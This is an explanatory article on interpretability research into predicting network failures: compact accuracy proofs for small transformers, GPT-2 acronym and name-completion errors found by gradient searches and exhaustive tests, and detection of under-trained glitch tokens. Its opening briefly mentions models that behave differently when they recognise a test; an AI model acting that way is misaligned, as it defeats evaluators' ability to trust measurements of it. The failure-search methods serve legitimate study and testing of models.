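ARC released its networks during an argument about what interpretability research should aim for. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. Nanda was blunter in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, calling the pursuit of near-complete understanding basically useless for studying models that behave differently when they recognise a test. The method that worked, in Nanda's view, was subtracting a model's internal activity on one prompt from its activity on another.

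Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar move. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team historically aimed to fully understand how networks work by splitting them into interpretable components. By December 2026 it was prioritizing work that could help safety within 18 months. It changed priorities partly because a complete account of the mechanisms has proved hard to obtain, and partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers urgently need other ways to monitor them.

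ARC accepts that the goal is distant but draws a different conclusion. It argues that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Large language models can easily do these tiny networks' tasks, so someone who fully understood a language model should easily understand a network with 432 weights. In *returning to arc*, ARC's executive director calls the search for mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet" and plans to pursue it. However, ARC hopes algorithms will do the work, and says its approach may not count as interpretability because the resulting estimates don't have to be human-readable.

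Other researchers are more hopeful about what people can read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons have short descriptions and that researchers can predict when they fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a language model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

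These findings are compatible with ARC's failure, because describing neurons is much easier than predicting how often the whole network errs. ARC had formulas for five neurons, which are more precise than descriptions in words, and still couldn't estimate the accuracy. An error can depend on many neurons together, and small inaccuracies in the account of each can add up to more than the 4.7% that needs explaining.

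Finding one class of failures requires much less than fully understanding the network. The researchers who predicted the doubled-letter and long-list failures had read only a few components of their models. They could not show that they had found all the failures, or calculate a model's failure rate without running it. ARC did both for the ten-weight network because six wedges cover every possible input.

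## Proving which sequences a maximum-finding transformer gets right

ARC solved each of the six wedges exactly, but most networks have too many pieces for that. An option that takes less computation is to sort the inputs into large groups and prove that the network gets even the worst member of a group right. With funding from ARC, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for small transformers that output the largest of several numbers, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A compact proof, in their sense, guarantees a minimum accuracy over all inputs and takes much less computation than running the model on every one of them.

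### Attending to the largest number and copying it

The main version of the model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63. It has one layer, one attention head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random starts, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible. The models get 99.92% of all sequences right on average, which leaves about 13,000 errors per model.

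The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. In the QK table, each increase of 1 in a number raises its attention score by about 1.24, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. The head attends from the last position, but the number there makes almost no difference to these scores. In the OV table, attending to a number raises that number's output score by about 22 more than it raises the other numbers' scores on average. The direct path and the order of the numbers contribute little.

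Copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers, up to about 6. When the head attends to a 3, for example, it may raise another number's score more than 3's. This could cause errors on sequences that contain only numbers up to 6, but there are only 2,401 of these (7⁴), so they account for less than a fifth of an average model's errors.

### From cases to a guarantee

Each proof combines a program with a general argument. The program reads the weights and returns a number, and the argument shows that this number never exceeds the true accuracy of any model with this design. A mistaken reading of the weights can therefore make the guarantee weak, but it can't make it false. (Gross and colleagues treat computer arithmetic as exact and leave rounding errors to future work.)

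The shorter proofs sort sequences by their largest number, their last number, and how many of the four numbers are smaller than the largest. This gives about 6,300 cases. Each case also has a gap $g$ and covers only sequences whose smaller numbers are all at least $g$ below the largest. For example, one case with a gap of 3 contains the sequences that end in 40 and whose other three numbers are all 37 or less. The program settles all 38³ = 54,872 of these sequences with a single check.

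The check uses four worst-case values:

- $a$ is the smallest share of attention that the largest number can get.
- $m$ is the smallest lead over any wrong answer that full attention to the largest number would give the right one.
- $r$ is the biggest lead that full attention to a smaller number could give a wrong answer.
- $e$ is the most that the direct path and the order of the numbers could add to a wrong answer's lead.

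The case passes if

$$a\,m - (1-a)\,r - e > 0.$$

In one model that Gross and colleagues examined closely, $m$ is typically about 7 and $r$ about 43. If we ignore $e$, the largest number needs more than 43/50, or 86%, of the attention. The program counts the sequences in all the cases that pass and divides by 16.8 million to get the guaranteed accuracy.

Researchers can spend as long as they need searching for good gaps beforehand, because the proof only has to check that the chosen gaps work. In the same model, most gaps are between 1 and 5. About 6.9% of sequences contain a number too close to the largest, so the proof does not cover them.

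### Repeated numbers as the worst case

Several copies of a smaller number can together draw more attention than the largest number does. For example, if the largest number's attention score is 1 higher than the smaller number's, it gets $e/(e+1)$, or 73%, of the attention against one copy of the smaller number, but $e/(e+3)$, or 48%, against three, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. Repetition also caused the failures on doubled letters, but those models failed by suppressing the right answer, not because copies of a wrong answer outweighed it.

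Gross and colleagues proved that the worst cases always have this form. If a sequence contains two different rivals, $x$ and $y$, then either replacing $y$ with a second $x$ or replacing $x$ with a second $y$ leaves the head's output at least as favourable to a given wrong answer. For example, again with invented numbers, suppose the largest number has an attention weight of 10 and gives the wrong answer −10 points, $x$ has a weight of 3 and gives it +10, and $y$ has a weight of 1 and gives it +12. The weighted average is −4.1 with one of each rival, which falls between −2.5 with two copies of $x$ and −6.3 with two copies of $y$. So if the model can handle every sequence that repeats a single rival from some set, it can handle every mixture of rivals from that set.

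The next table uses the measured advantage of 1.24 per step and assumes that any other numbers are too small to matter.

| Gap between largest number and rival | Attention on the largest, one copy of the rival | Attention on the largest, three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 53% |
| 2 | 92% | 80% |
| 3 | 98% | 93% |
| 4 | 99% | 98% |

With a threshold of 86%, a smaller number that appears once must be at least 2 below the largest number, and one that appears three times must be at least 3 below it.

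The threshold is pessimistic, however, because attending to 39 mainly helps 39, and by about 22 points rather than 43. On 40, 39, 39, 39, a model that puts 53% of its attention on the 40 should therefore narrowly get the answer right. It should get it wrong if the advantage per step is less than ln 3, or 1.10. In the closely examined model, the advantage averages 1.22 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the model probably fails on some sequences of this form. But only 252 sequences consist of one number and three copies of the number just below it, so most of an average model's errors must have other causes.

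### A list of suspects

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. One runs the model on every sequence. Another, the cubic proof, checks every sequence with a single repeated rival. This takes about 180,000 checks, and the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. The other 100 are variations on the method with gaps. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the average accuracy and the average guarantee.

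| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Sequences not certified | Real errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% (exact) | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 13,000 | 100% |
| Cubic proof | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 790,000 | 1.7% |
| Gaps | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) | 5.0 million | 0.27% |
| Gaps, with shortcuts for attention and the direct path | 28.3% | 2²¹ (2 million) | 12.0 million | 0.11% |

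A valid proof never certifies a wrong answer, so the uncertified sequences include every real failure, along with sequences that the model gets right but for which the bound is too loose. With the cubic proof, the model gets more than 98% of the uncertified sequences right, but errors are still about 21 times as common among them as among random sequences. Running the model on these 790,000 sequences would find every error with less than 5% of the runs that a full search needs.

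A rule can also describe the suspects. For each combination of largest number, last number and number of rivals, the cubic program lists the rivals that pass its check. A sequence is a suspect if it contains a rival that isn't on the list for its combination.

Random testing gives a much better estimate of average accuracy. A test of 10,000 sequences would typically come within 0.03 percentage points of the true accuracy, while the cubic guarantee is more than 4 points too low. But the proof can rule out errors on sequences that a random test didn't include, and Gross and colleagues point out that it therefore gives a guarantee for any other distribution of inputs. If users mostly sent sequences with near-ties, someone could give those cases more weight and see how far the guaranteed accuracy falls.

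The cubic proof's advantage over running every input grows quickly with sequence length. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models on sequences of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. The proof guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, in under two minutes. Running every sequence of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The 11.6% of these sequences without a certificate are also too many to check one by one, although researchers could still test a random sample.

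### Shorter proofs need more understanding

Gross and colleagues measured how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the separate numbers it has to take from the model as given. A proof that runs every sequence treats the model as a black box, so it takes 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. The cubic proof uses the fact that the model consists of a few tables, which together have about 12,800 entries. Some of the shorter proofs also use one row of the attention table in place of all 64, because the rows are nearly identical.

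Without such facts, short proofs guarantee very little. When two parts of a calculation both depend on the last number, a quick bound takes the worst value of each part separately, so it may use 5 as the last number in one part and 60 in the other. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of the last number from one part to the other, which works because that effect varies little. Without this step, the basic gap method's guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

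The guarantee also depends on how accurate the simplification is. Proofs that replace the attention table with a single repeated pattern usually gave higher guarantees for models whose table was closer to that pattern. For one group of strategies, this closeness explained 41% of the variation in the guarantee between models.

Each simplification still discards some information, so the shortest proofs have the weakest guarantees. None of the strategies includes a shortcut for the OV table, which is why the last two strategies in the table take about the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the model.

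### Small errors that compound

The attention table is the product of four matrices. After Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each one, what remained looked like random noise. In one model, the product of these remainders changes the difference between any two attention scores in the same row by less than 1.85. Increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 7, so the true error is at most about a quarter of that.

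A shorter proof has to bound this error without multiplying the matrices. The quickest method measures the size of each remainder as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then multiplies the sizes. The four sizes are a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10, and their product is 1,932. Multiplying this by the square root of 2 gives a bound of 2,732 on the error in the difference between two scores. That is equivalent to 390 steps, but the numbers span only 63, so the bound is too loose to rule anything out.

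The bound is so high because it assumes that each matrix passes on the error in exactly the direction that the next one amplifies most. The real errors point in unrelated directions and mostly don't build up. Better methods reduced the bound to 43, and to 5.67 with some of the multiplication done in full. The usable method that needed the least computation gave 97, or about 14 steps.

Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors, and they expect it to be worse in deeper networks, where errors pass through more layers. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up. They suggest assuming typical noise instead of the worst possible noise, which gives estimates without guarantees.

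### Modular addition and permutations

Proofs for other tasks had to handle nonlinear layers, which the maximum-finding models lack. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied one-layer transformers with an MLP layer that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. They found that the layer's 512 neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing one rectangle under a curve, and used this to bound the approximation error on every input. In their main model, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral, while the true error was between 3% and 5%. The bound applies to the MLP layer's output and doesn't guarantee the model's accuracy.

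Their analysis also shows how a partial reading can predict a weakness that the model has largely repaired. According to the previous account of these models, the score of a candidate answer $c$ for inputs $a$ and $b$ is a sum of terms of the form

$$\left|\cos\!\big(k(a-b)/2\big)\right| \cos\!\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

for a few frequencies $k$. The second factor is largest for the right answer, but the first can be close to zero. When $k = 2\pi \times 12/59$ and the inputs differ by 27, for example, it reduces the term to about 3% of its full strength. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which favours the right answer most when the main signal vanishes. The models were right on all possible inputs.

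Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. For the proof, they built an idealised network that exactly follows their explanation of how a trained network works. The proof certifies that the trained network is right on an input if the idealised network's lead for the right answer is greater than the largest possible difference between the two networks' outputs. Because of symmetry, the idealised network has the same lead on every input, so one run is enough to find it.

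For 45% of the networks, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing. Many of these networks didn't match the explanation, for instance because they lacked some of the neurons it described. But they still did the task correctly, since the average accuracy of all 100 networks was 100%. Every input to those networks was a suspect, even though they failed on practically none. A long list of suspects may therefore reflect gaps in the researchers' understanding more than faults in the network.

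This makes compact proofs useful for comparing explanations. An earlier account of the same kind of network yielded no guarantee for any of the 100. Yet when Wu and colleagues intervened on a network they knew didn't fit that account, they got results similar to those its proponents had reported in its favour. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science and considered compact proofs promising. (Jaburi also worked on the study of rearrangements.) A weak guarantee doesn't prove an explanation wrong, though, because a better proof based on the same explanation might give a stronger one.

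### Attempts at larger models

People wrote all of these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models and proposes deriving the proofs from a crosscoder, a separate network trained to break a model's internal activity into simpler features.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used automated solvers to check claims about the circuits for particular tasks in a model the size of GPT-2. To make this possible, Somani removed the model's normalisation layers, replaced the attention heads in the circuits with short programs and adjusted how the model used the programs' output. The guarantees apply to this altered model on stated sets of inputs, so they don't show where the original model fails.

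*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends worst-case bounds to attention in a synthetic transformer with up to four layers. Its certificates show that a mechanism found on one input also holds under small numerical changes to that input. They don't cover swapping one token for another, so they can't yet certify a whole class of sequences, such as those in which a rival to the maximum is repeated.

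## Letters and names that GPT-2 gets wrong

Researchers can also first search for inputs that a model gets wrong, then look inside the model for the cause. Much of this work uses GPT-2 Small, the smallest version, which runs on a laptop but still writes ordinary English. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Head 10.10 is head 10 in layer 10, with both numbers counted from 0.

### Finding the heads that complete acronyms

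*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) studies how GPT-2 Small completes three-letter acronyms. After "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", the model should write "O". The test prompts used random single-token nouns, as in "The Slam Quick Amp (SQ". The paper scores each answer by its logit difference, the logit of the right letter minus the highest logit of any wrong letter, so a negative score means an error.

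Activation patching identified the heads that matter. The method runs the model on two prompts that differ only in the third noun, then copies one head's output from the second run into the first. If the logit difference falls sharply, that head was carrying information about the third noun. Copying from a real prompt keeps the model's internal activity realistic, whereas setting a head's output to zero can create a state that never occurs in normal use. Of the model's 144 heads, 10.10, 8.11 and 9.9 had the largest effects.

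The same researchers had already read the weights of these heads in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024). They passed each capital letter through the OV matrices of four heads, these three and 11.4, and converted the results into output scores. Each letter clearly raised its own score in the sum over all four heads, though the pattern was faint for head 8.11 alone. This explains how the model gets acronyms right, but the researchers did not use it to predict which letters the model would get wrong.

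### Searching for words that cause errors

García-Carrasco and colleagues searched for failures with gradients. A gradient shows how to change some numbers slightly so that a loss falls as fast as possible. Training uses it to change the weights, but this search keeps the weights fixed and changes the third noun. The loss is based on how much higher the model scores the correct letter than the highest-scoring wrong one, so reducing the loss pushes the model towards an error.

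The search can't change a noun in small steps, so it changes the noun's embedding instead. At each step it finds the real noun with the nearest embedding, computes the gradient there, and moves its working embedding a little in the direction that lowers the loss. At the end it takes the nearest real noun. García-Carrasco and colleagues repeated this in batches of 128 until they had 1,000 prompts that the model got wrong.

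They then compared the initial letters of the failing nouns with those in the original data, using

$$\Delta p = \frac{p_{\text{failures}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}.$$

They report that A and S were 6 and 3 times as likely to appear among the failures. (The formula measures the increase, so if 6 and 3 are values of $\Delta p$, the letters were really 7 and 4 times as common.)

These figures aren't failure rates, because the gradient search that found the 1,000 failures reaches some nouns more easily than others. If the failures were a random sample of all failures, a letter that is 7 times as common among them would have 7 times the average failure rate. Importance sampling would correct for the uneven search by giving less weight to the inputs it finds more easily, but no such correction was made here. Running the model on random acronyms that end in A would measure its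 failure rate on them directly.

García-Carrasco and colleagues argue that gradients are better than brute force because the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. This growth matters less when only one word changes. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so trying every one-token noun in a given prompt takes fewer than 50,000 runs.

### The push towards Q

To find out which head caused the errors, they used logit attribution. Because a transformer's components add their outputs together, each head's share of a logit can be calculated separately. If we treat the final normalisation step as linear, a head with output $h$ adds

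$$W_U[k] \cdot h$$

to the logit of token $k$, where $W_U[k]$ is the part of the unembedding matrix that belongs to that token. Subtracting the figure for the wrong letter from the figure for the right one gives the head's contribution to the right letter's lead.

On the failures with A, all three heads made negative contributions, and head 10.10's was by far the largest. The researchers calculated what this head added to each capital letter and found that it consistently favoured Q. It also favoured Q on the failures with S.

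The paper doesn't explain why head 10.10 pushes towards Q. The head might attend to the right noun but write the wrong letter, which would be a fault in its OV matrix. It might instead attend to the wrong token, which is plausible because an earlier study by the same researchers found that it also attends to the end of the previous word. The paper doesn't compare these failures with A and S nouns that the model gets right, so the push towards Q may not be specific to the failures. It also doesn't test whether disabling the head corrects them. Logit attribution can't replace that test because it leaves out a head's effects through later layers.

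### Nine million sentences

Head 10.10 also helps with indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this ability in GPT-2 Small to 26 heads. Some detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from John, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name. Head 9.9 is a name mover, and 10.10 partly replaces the main name movers when researchers disable them. On 100,000 random prompts, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

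Some errors occur in clusters that that average doesn't show. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran three sizes of GPT-2 on all of the about 9 million prompts that fit the templates in which the giver's name comes first.

| Model | Prompts where the wrong name scored higher | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | About 125,000 | 1.348% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4,143 | 0.044% |
| GPT-2 Large | 5,986 | 0.064% |

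To look for patterns, ronakrm split the prompts by one slot at a time, for example into those where Lisa is the giver and those where someone else is, and compared the average logit differences. In GPT-2 Small, the prompts with Lisa as the giver stood out. When ronakrm split these by recipient, the average was about 1.8 for most names, but only 0.02 for Katie and between 0.20 and 0.28 for Alicia, Michelle, Samantha and Lindsay.

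We can estimate failure rates from the published averages and standard deviations by assuming that the logit differences follow a normal distribution. By this estimate, GPT-2 Small fails on about half of the prompts in which Lisa gives something to Katie, and about 9% of all prompts with Lisa as the giver. But Lisa is one of about 100 names, so these prompts account for only about 7% of the failures.

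The same one-slot grouping showed nothing interesting in the two larger models, but their failures could still be concentrated in a few pairs of names. Each pair has roughly 900 prompts, so all of GPT-2 Medium's failures could fit into five pairs. Each pair makes up only about 1% of the prompts with a given giver, so even a complete failure on one pair would barely change that giver's average.

### Errors that the circuit misses

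Wang and colleagues had used the circuit to find a different failure. Since the model relies on detecting the repeated name, they predicted that repeating the recipient's name as well would cause errors. In one of their prompts, John and Mary go to the store, an extra sentence says that Mary had a good day, and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone. With the recipient's name repeated in this way, the error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence repeated the giver's name instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase.

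They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also don't fully understand the failure, because the heads that steer attention away from the giver now attend to the repeated recipient too, which never happens in the original prompts.

The 26 heads explain few of the errors on ordinary prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tested them on 26,000 new prompts, with the other heads fixed at their average outputs. The 26 heads reproduced 14% of the full model's 225 errors. Restoring other heads at 63 selected combinations of head and position raised that share to 75%, while agreement on the prompts the model got right fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

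Much of what the circuit had left out concerned the object being given. The restored heads read the object word, which changed how strongly later heads steered attention away from the giver. For 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, replacing the information about the object with information about "snack" restored the right name. The way the model processed the recipient's name also mattered. Copying over only that information for the name movers reproduced 35 of the errors. This could help explain why failures are concentrated on particular names, but the study did not test Lisa and Katie.

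Objects can have much larger effects under a stricter test that counts any next word other than the recipient's name as a failure. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 Small on 300 prompts with eight different objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" but on only 19 of the other 255. In five random sets of prompts, the failure rate for keys was between 75% and 93%. However, many of these failures may have been reasonable predictions of a phrase like "the keys to the car".

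They also looked for a cause inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. On the keys prompts, the feature most strongly associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys". Removing it lowered accuracy on those prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%, and in the other four sets of prompts a different feature was most strongly associated with failure, so these results don't show that the model was confusing two kinds of key. Simply sorting the failures by object had already identified the class.

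### Comparing input searches with reading weights

| | Fixed in advance | Main cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acronym search | Task, prompt pattern and list of nouns | A laptop graphics card | 1,000 failures, with A and S overrepresented |
| Test of all name prompts | Task, templates and word lists | About 9 million runs per model | A complete list of failures, some of them grouped by name |
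| Repeated recipient, from GPT-2's circuit | Task and templates for tracing the circuit | Researchers' time and many patching runs | A rule for writing new failing prompts |
| Doubled letters, from the weights | Training task | Researcher's time | A rule for writing new failing sequences |

At about 20 tokens per prompt, the 9 million runs of GPT-2 Small required roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, which one data-centre graphics card can do in under an hour. But the number of runs is the product of the number of options in each slot of the template, so doubling the givers, recipients, places and objects would require 16 times as many runs. The effort of reading weights depends much more on how complicated the mechanism is than on the number of possible prompts. Even in OpenAI's sparse models, each circuit took about one researcher-day of work.

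An exhaustive test also covers only the prompts that fit its templates. None of the 9 million prompts repeated the recipient's name, so the test could not have found the failure that Wang and colleagues derived from the circuit. They needed templates too, because patching compares matched prompts, but they could then use the mechanism to infer a failure outside those templates.

Some failing classes are also more useful as rules than others. Failures are common when Lisa is the giver, but that gives no reason to expect them with any other name. Researchers can apply the rule "the recipient's name appears twice" to new names and sentences, because it comes with a reason for the failures. The rule is still far from exact, since GPT-2 Small gets about three-quarters of those prompts right.

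### Searches on newer models

GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so these errors are mainly of historical interest. On newer models, researchers have used internal measurements to find failures but have not been able to describe them as a class. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for rewordings of multiple-choice questions that make Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, change a right answer to a wrong one. They scored each rewording by how confidently the model answered the original question, how far the rewording shifted the model's internal activity at layer 52, and how much that shift grew by layer 54.

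The search began with 241 questions. For each one, it kept the four rewordings with the highest predicted risk, generated variants of them, and repeated this for three rounds. The researchers hid the model's answers until the end. Of the 964 final selections, 20.0% caused errors, compared with 2.5% of rewordings chosen for their low predicted risk. The 8.1% failure rate for unselected rewordings in their earlier data may be a fairer comparison, although those were rewordings of different questions.

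Before revealing the answers, Hu and colleagues sorted the rewordings into 12 groups by the kind of change. No group gave a rule that held across questions. The failures may not follow ordinary linguistic categories, or the search may have generated too narrow a range of rewordings to reveal a pattern.

Patching becomes difficult when researchers can't control the prompts. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it operated live websites. At each step the model had to choose from a list of available actions, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, it would try to type into a search box that the page didn't have. Successful and failed steps came from different pages, tasks and histories, so there were no matched pairs to patch between. The researchers tried to create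 pairs by deleting the valid action the model had chosen, but the model then invented an action only 38% of the time, and the two runs soon diverged.

The best adjustment to attention heads and MLP layers corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. Predicting invented actions was easier. A probe that read the model's internal activity before the model began to answer gave an invented action a higher risk score than a valid one about 80% of the time. Pushing the activity along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones, but much of this benefit disappeared after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions.

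Starting from the mechanism has also worked on a commercial model, though on a narrow task. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text of a fixed width. Several attention heads compare the number of characters so far with the width of earlier lines. The researchers predicted from the weights that each head would respond most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line, and measurements confirmed this. With only one of these heads, the model could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. The researchers also found character sequences that disrupt the count, which they call visual illusions.

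## Tokens that language models have hardly been trained on

Language models can fail on texts that contain an under-trained token, which is one that is in the model's vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in its training data. Anyone with the weights can check a model's embeddings for signs of under-training in seconds, whereas tracing a mechanism can take days for a single task. Researchers have therefore looked for under-trained tokens in dozens of language models, some of them in commercial use.

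### How such tokens get into the vocabulary

The vocabulary comes from a tokenizer, a program that developers build before they train the model. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text into a new token. This sample often differs from the model's training data. If it includes a website that developers later leave out, strings that are common on that site get their own tokens, but those tokens rarely or never appear in the training data.

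Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins noticed the effects in 2023 while clustering the tokens of GPT models by their embeddings. One cluster contained odd strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a leading space). When asked to repeat one of these strings, the models often gave evasive or made-up answers. Several of the strings were the usernames of people trying to count to infinity on a Reddit forum that developers often exclude from training data. Researchers now call these tokens glitch tokens.

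BPE also leaves fragments of longer tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2's tokenizer had to build " TheNitrome" before it could build the user name " TheNitromeFan". The fragment now occurs only when something other than "Fan" follows it, which is almost never. One document can be enough to create a token. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several Swiss German tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to a single file of solutions for a Wordle game.

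### The trace that training leaves

Each token $i$ has an input vector $e_i$ in the embedding matrix $W_E$ and an output vector $u_i$ in the unembedding matrix $W_U$. Some models have tied embeddings, which means they use the same vector for both.

The loss changes $e_i$ only when token $i$ appears in the input. Otherwise the vector stays at its starting value or shrinks through weight decay, which multiplies weights by slightly less than 1 at every step. For example, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step multiplies an unused vector by 0.99997, which leaves about 5% of its length after 100,000 steps.

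Output vectors change at every step, because the softmax gives every token some probability. If the model's final vector is $h$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, one step of plain gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss changes $u_i$ by

$$\Delta u_i = \eta\,\big(y_i - P(i)\big)\,h,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is the right answer and 0 if it isn't. For a token that is never the right answer, every change is a small step away from $h$. All such tokens get nearly the same series of pushes, so their output vectors end up pointing in nearly the same direction.

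Land and Bartolo turned both effects into indicators. In untied models they use the length of the input vector, $\lVert e_i \rVert$, and suspect the tokens with the shortest vectors. In tied models they first average the output vectors of some tokens that they know to be unused, such as placeholders that the developers reserved for later. If this average is $r$, the indicator is the cosine distance

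$$d_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot r}{\lVert u_i \rVert\, \lVert r \rVert}.$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The tokens with the smallest distances are suspected of being under-trained.

In an invented example with only two numbers per vector, two placeholders have the vectors (−1.0, 0.2) and (−0.8, −0.2), so their mean $r$ is (−0.9, 0). A rare user name has the vector (−1.2, 0.1). Its dot product with $r$ is 1.08, and the two vectors have lengths 1.204 and 0.9, so the cosine distance between them is 1 − 1.08/1.084, or about 0.003.

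| Token (invented) | Output vector | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rare user name | (−1.2, 0.1) | 0.003 |
| "harbour" | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| "the" | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 |

Ranking all the tokens in a vocabulary by the length of their input vectors takes very little computation. Llama 3 8B has 128,256 tokens, each with an input vector of 4,096 numbers, so computing all the lengths takes about 525 million multiplications. Processing one token of text with the model takes about 15 times as many.

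### Confirming the suspects

A short vector doesn't prove that a model will misbehave. Land and Bartolo therefore tested the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary in each of 24 open models, leaving out tokens that they couldn't put into a prompt. They wrote three prompts that should lead a model to produce the token:

- a device repeats its input exactly, with 19 examples before the model's turn;
- a user asks an assistant what the token means, after an example in which the answer starts by repeating the phrase;
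- the token appears several times in a row, in a phrase that supposedly repeats forever.

The model generates three tokens after each of three prompts, which gives it nine chances to produce the right one. Land and Bartolo count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% at all nine positions. After 19 examples of exact repetition, a perfect predictor would have a loss near 0 where the token should be repeated. The loss on a confirmed token is above 4.6 (−ln 0.01), and nearly all of it is excess loss.

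Across the 24 models, 11,210 of 47,279 suspect tokens were confirmed, or 24%. The rate for a single model was typically between 5% and 50%, and the confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Google's Gemma model families account for three-quarters of the confirmed tokens. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 had 2,450 confirmed tokens out of 2,966 suspects.

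To see how many failing tokens the 2% cutoff misses, Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens of OLMo v1.7, a model whose training data is public. They confirmed that 191 tokens fail, and 175 of these were among the 993 suspects. Testing only the suspects, 2% of the tokens, would therefore have found 92% of the failing ones. The indicator also correlated closely with how often each token occurred in the training data, even for common tokens.

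### Borrowed tokenizers

The number of failing tokens depends heavily on how well the tokenizer's training data matches the model's. This effect is easy to see because several of the models share a tokenizer.

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 |
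| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 |

GPT-NeoX and Pythia were trained on the Pile, the same text used to build their tokenizer. OLMo's developers reused that tokenizer with different training data, and OLMo has more than ten times as many failing tokens. " SolidGoldMagikarp" fails in GPT-J and Phi-2 but isn't among the confirmed failing tokens in GPT-2.

A capable model may be able to copy a token that rarely appeared in its training data, so data isn't the only factor in these failures. Gemma 2B failed on 3,161 tokens and Gemma 7B on 800, although they have the same vocabulary. Differences in their training could also explain part of that gap.

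### Why ordinary tests miss them

If a token makes up one in a billion tokens of ordinary text, a test set of 10 million tokens has a 1% chance of containing it. Filters that remove a website from the training data usually remove it from held-out test data too. People who write exam-style benchmarks have no reason to include strings like "$PostalCodesNL".

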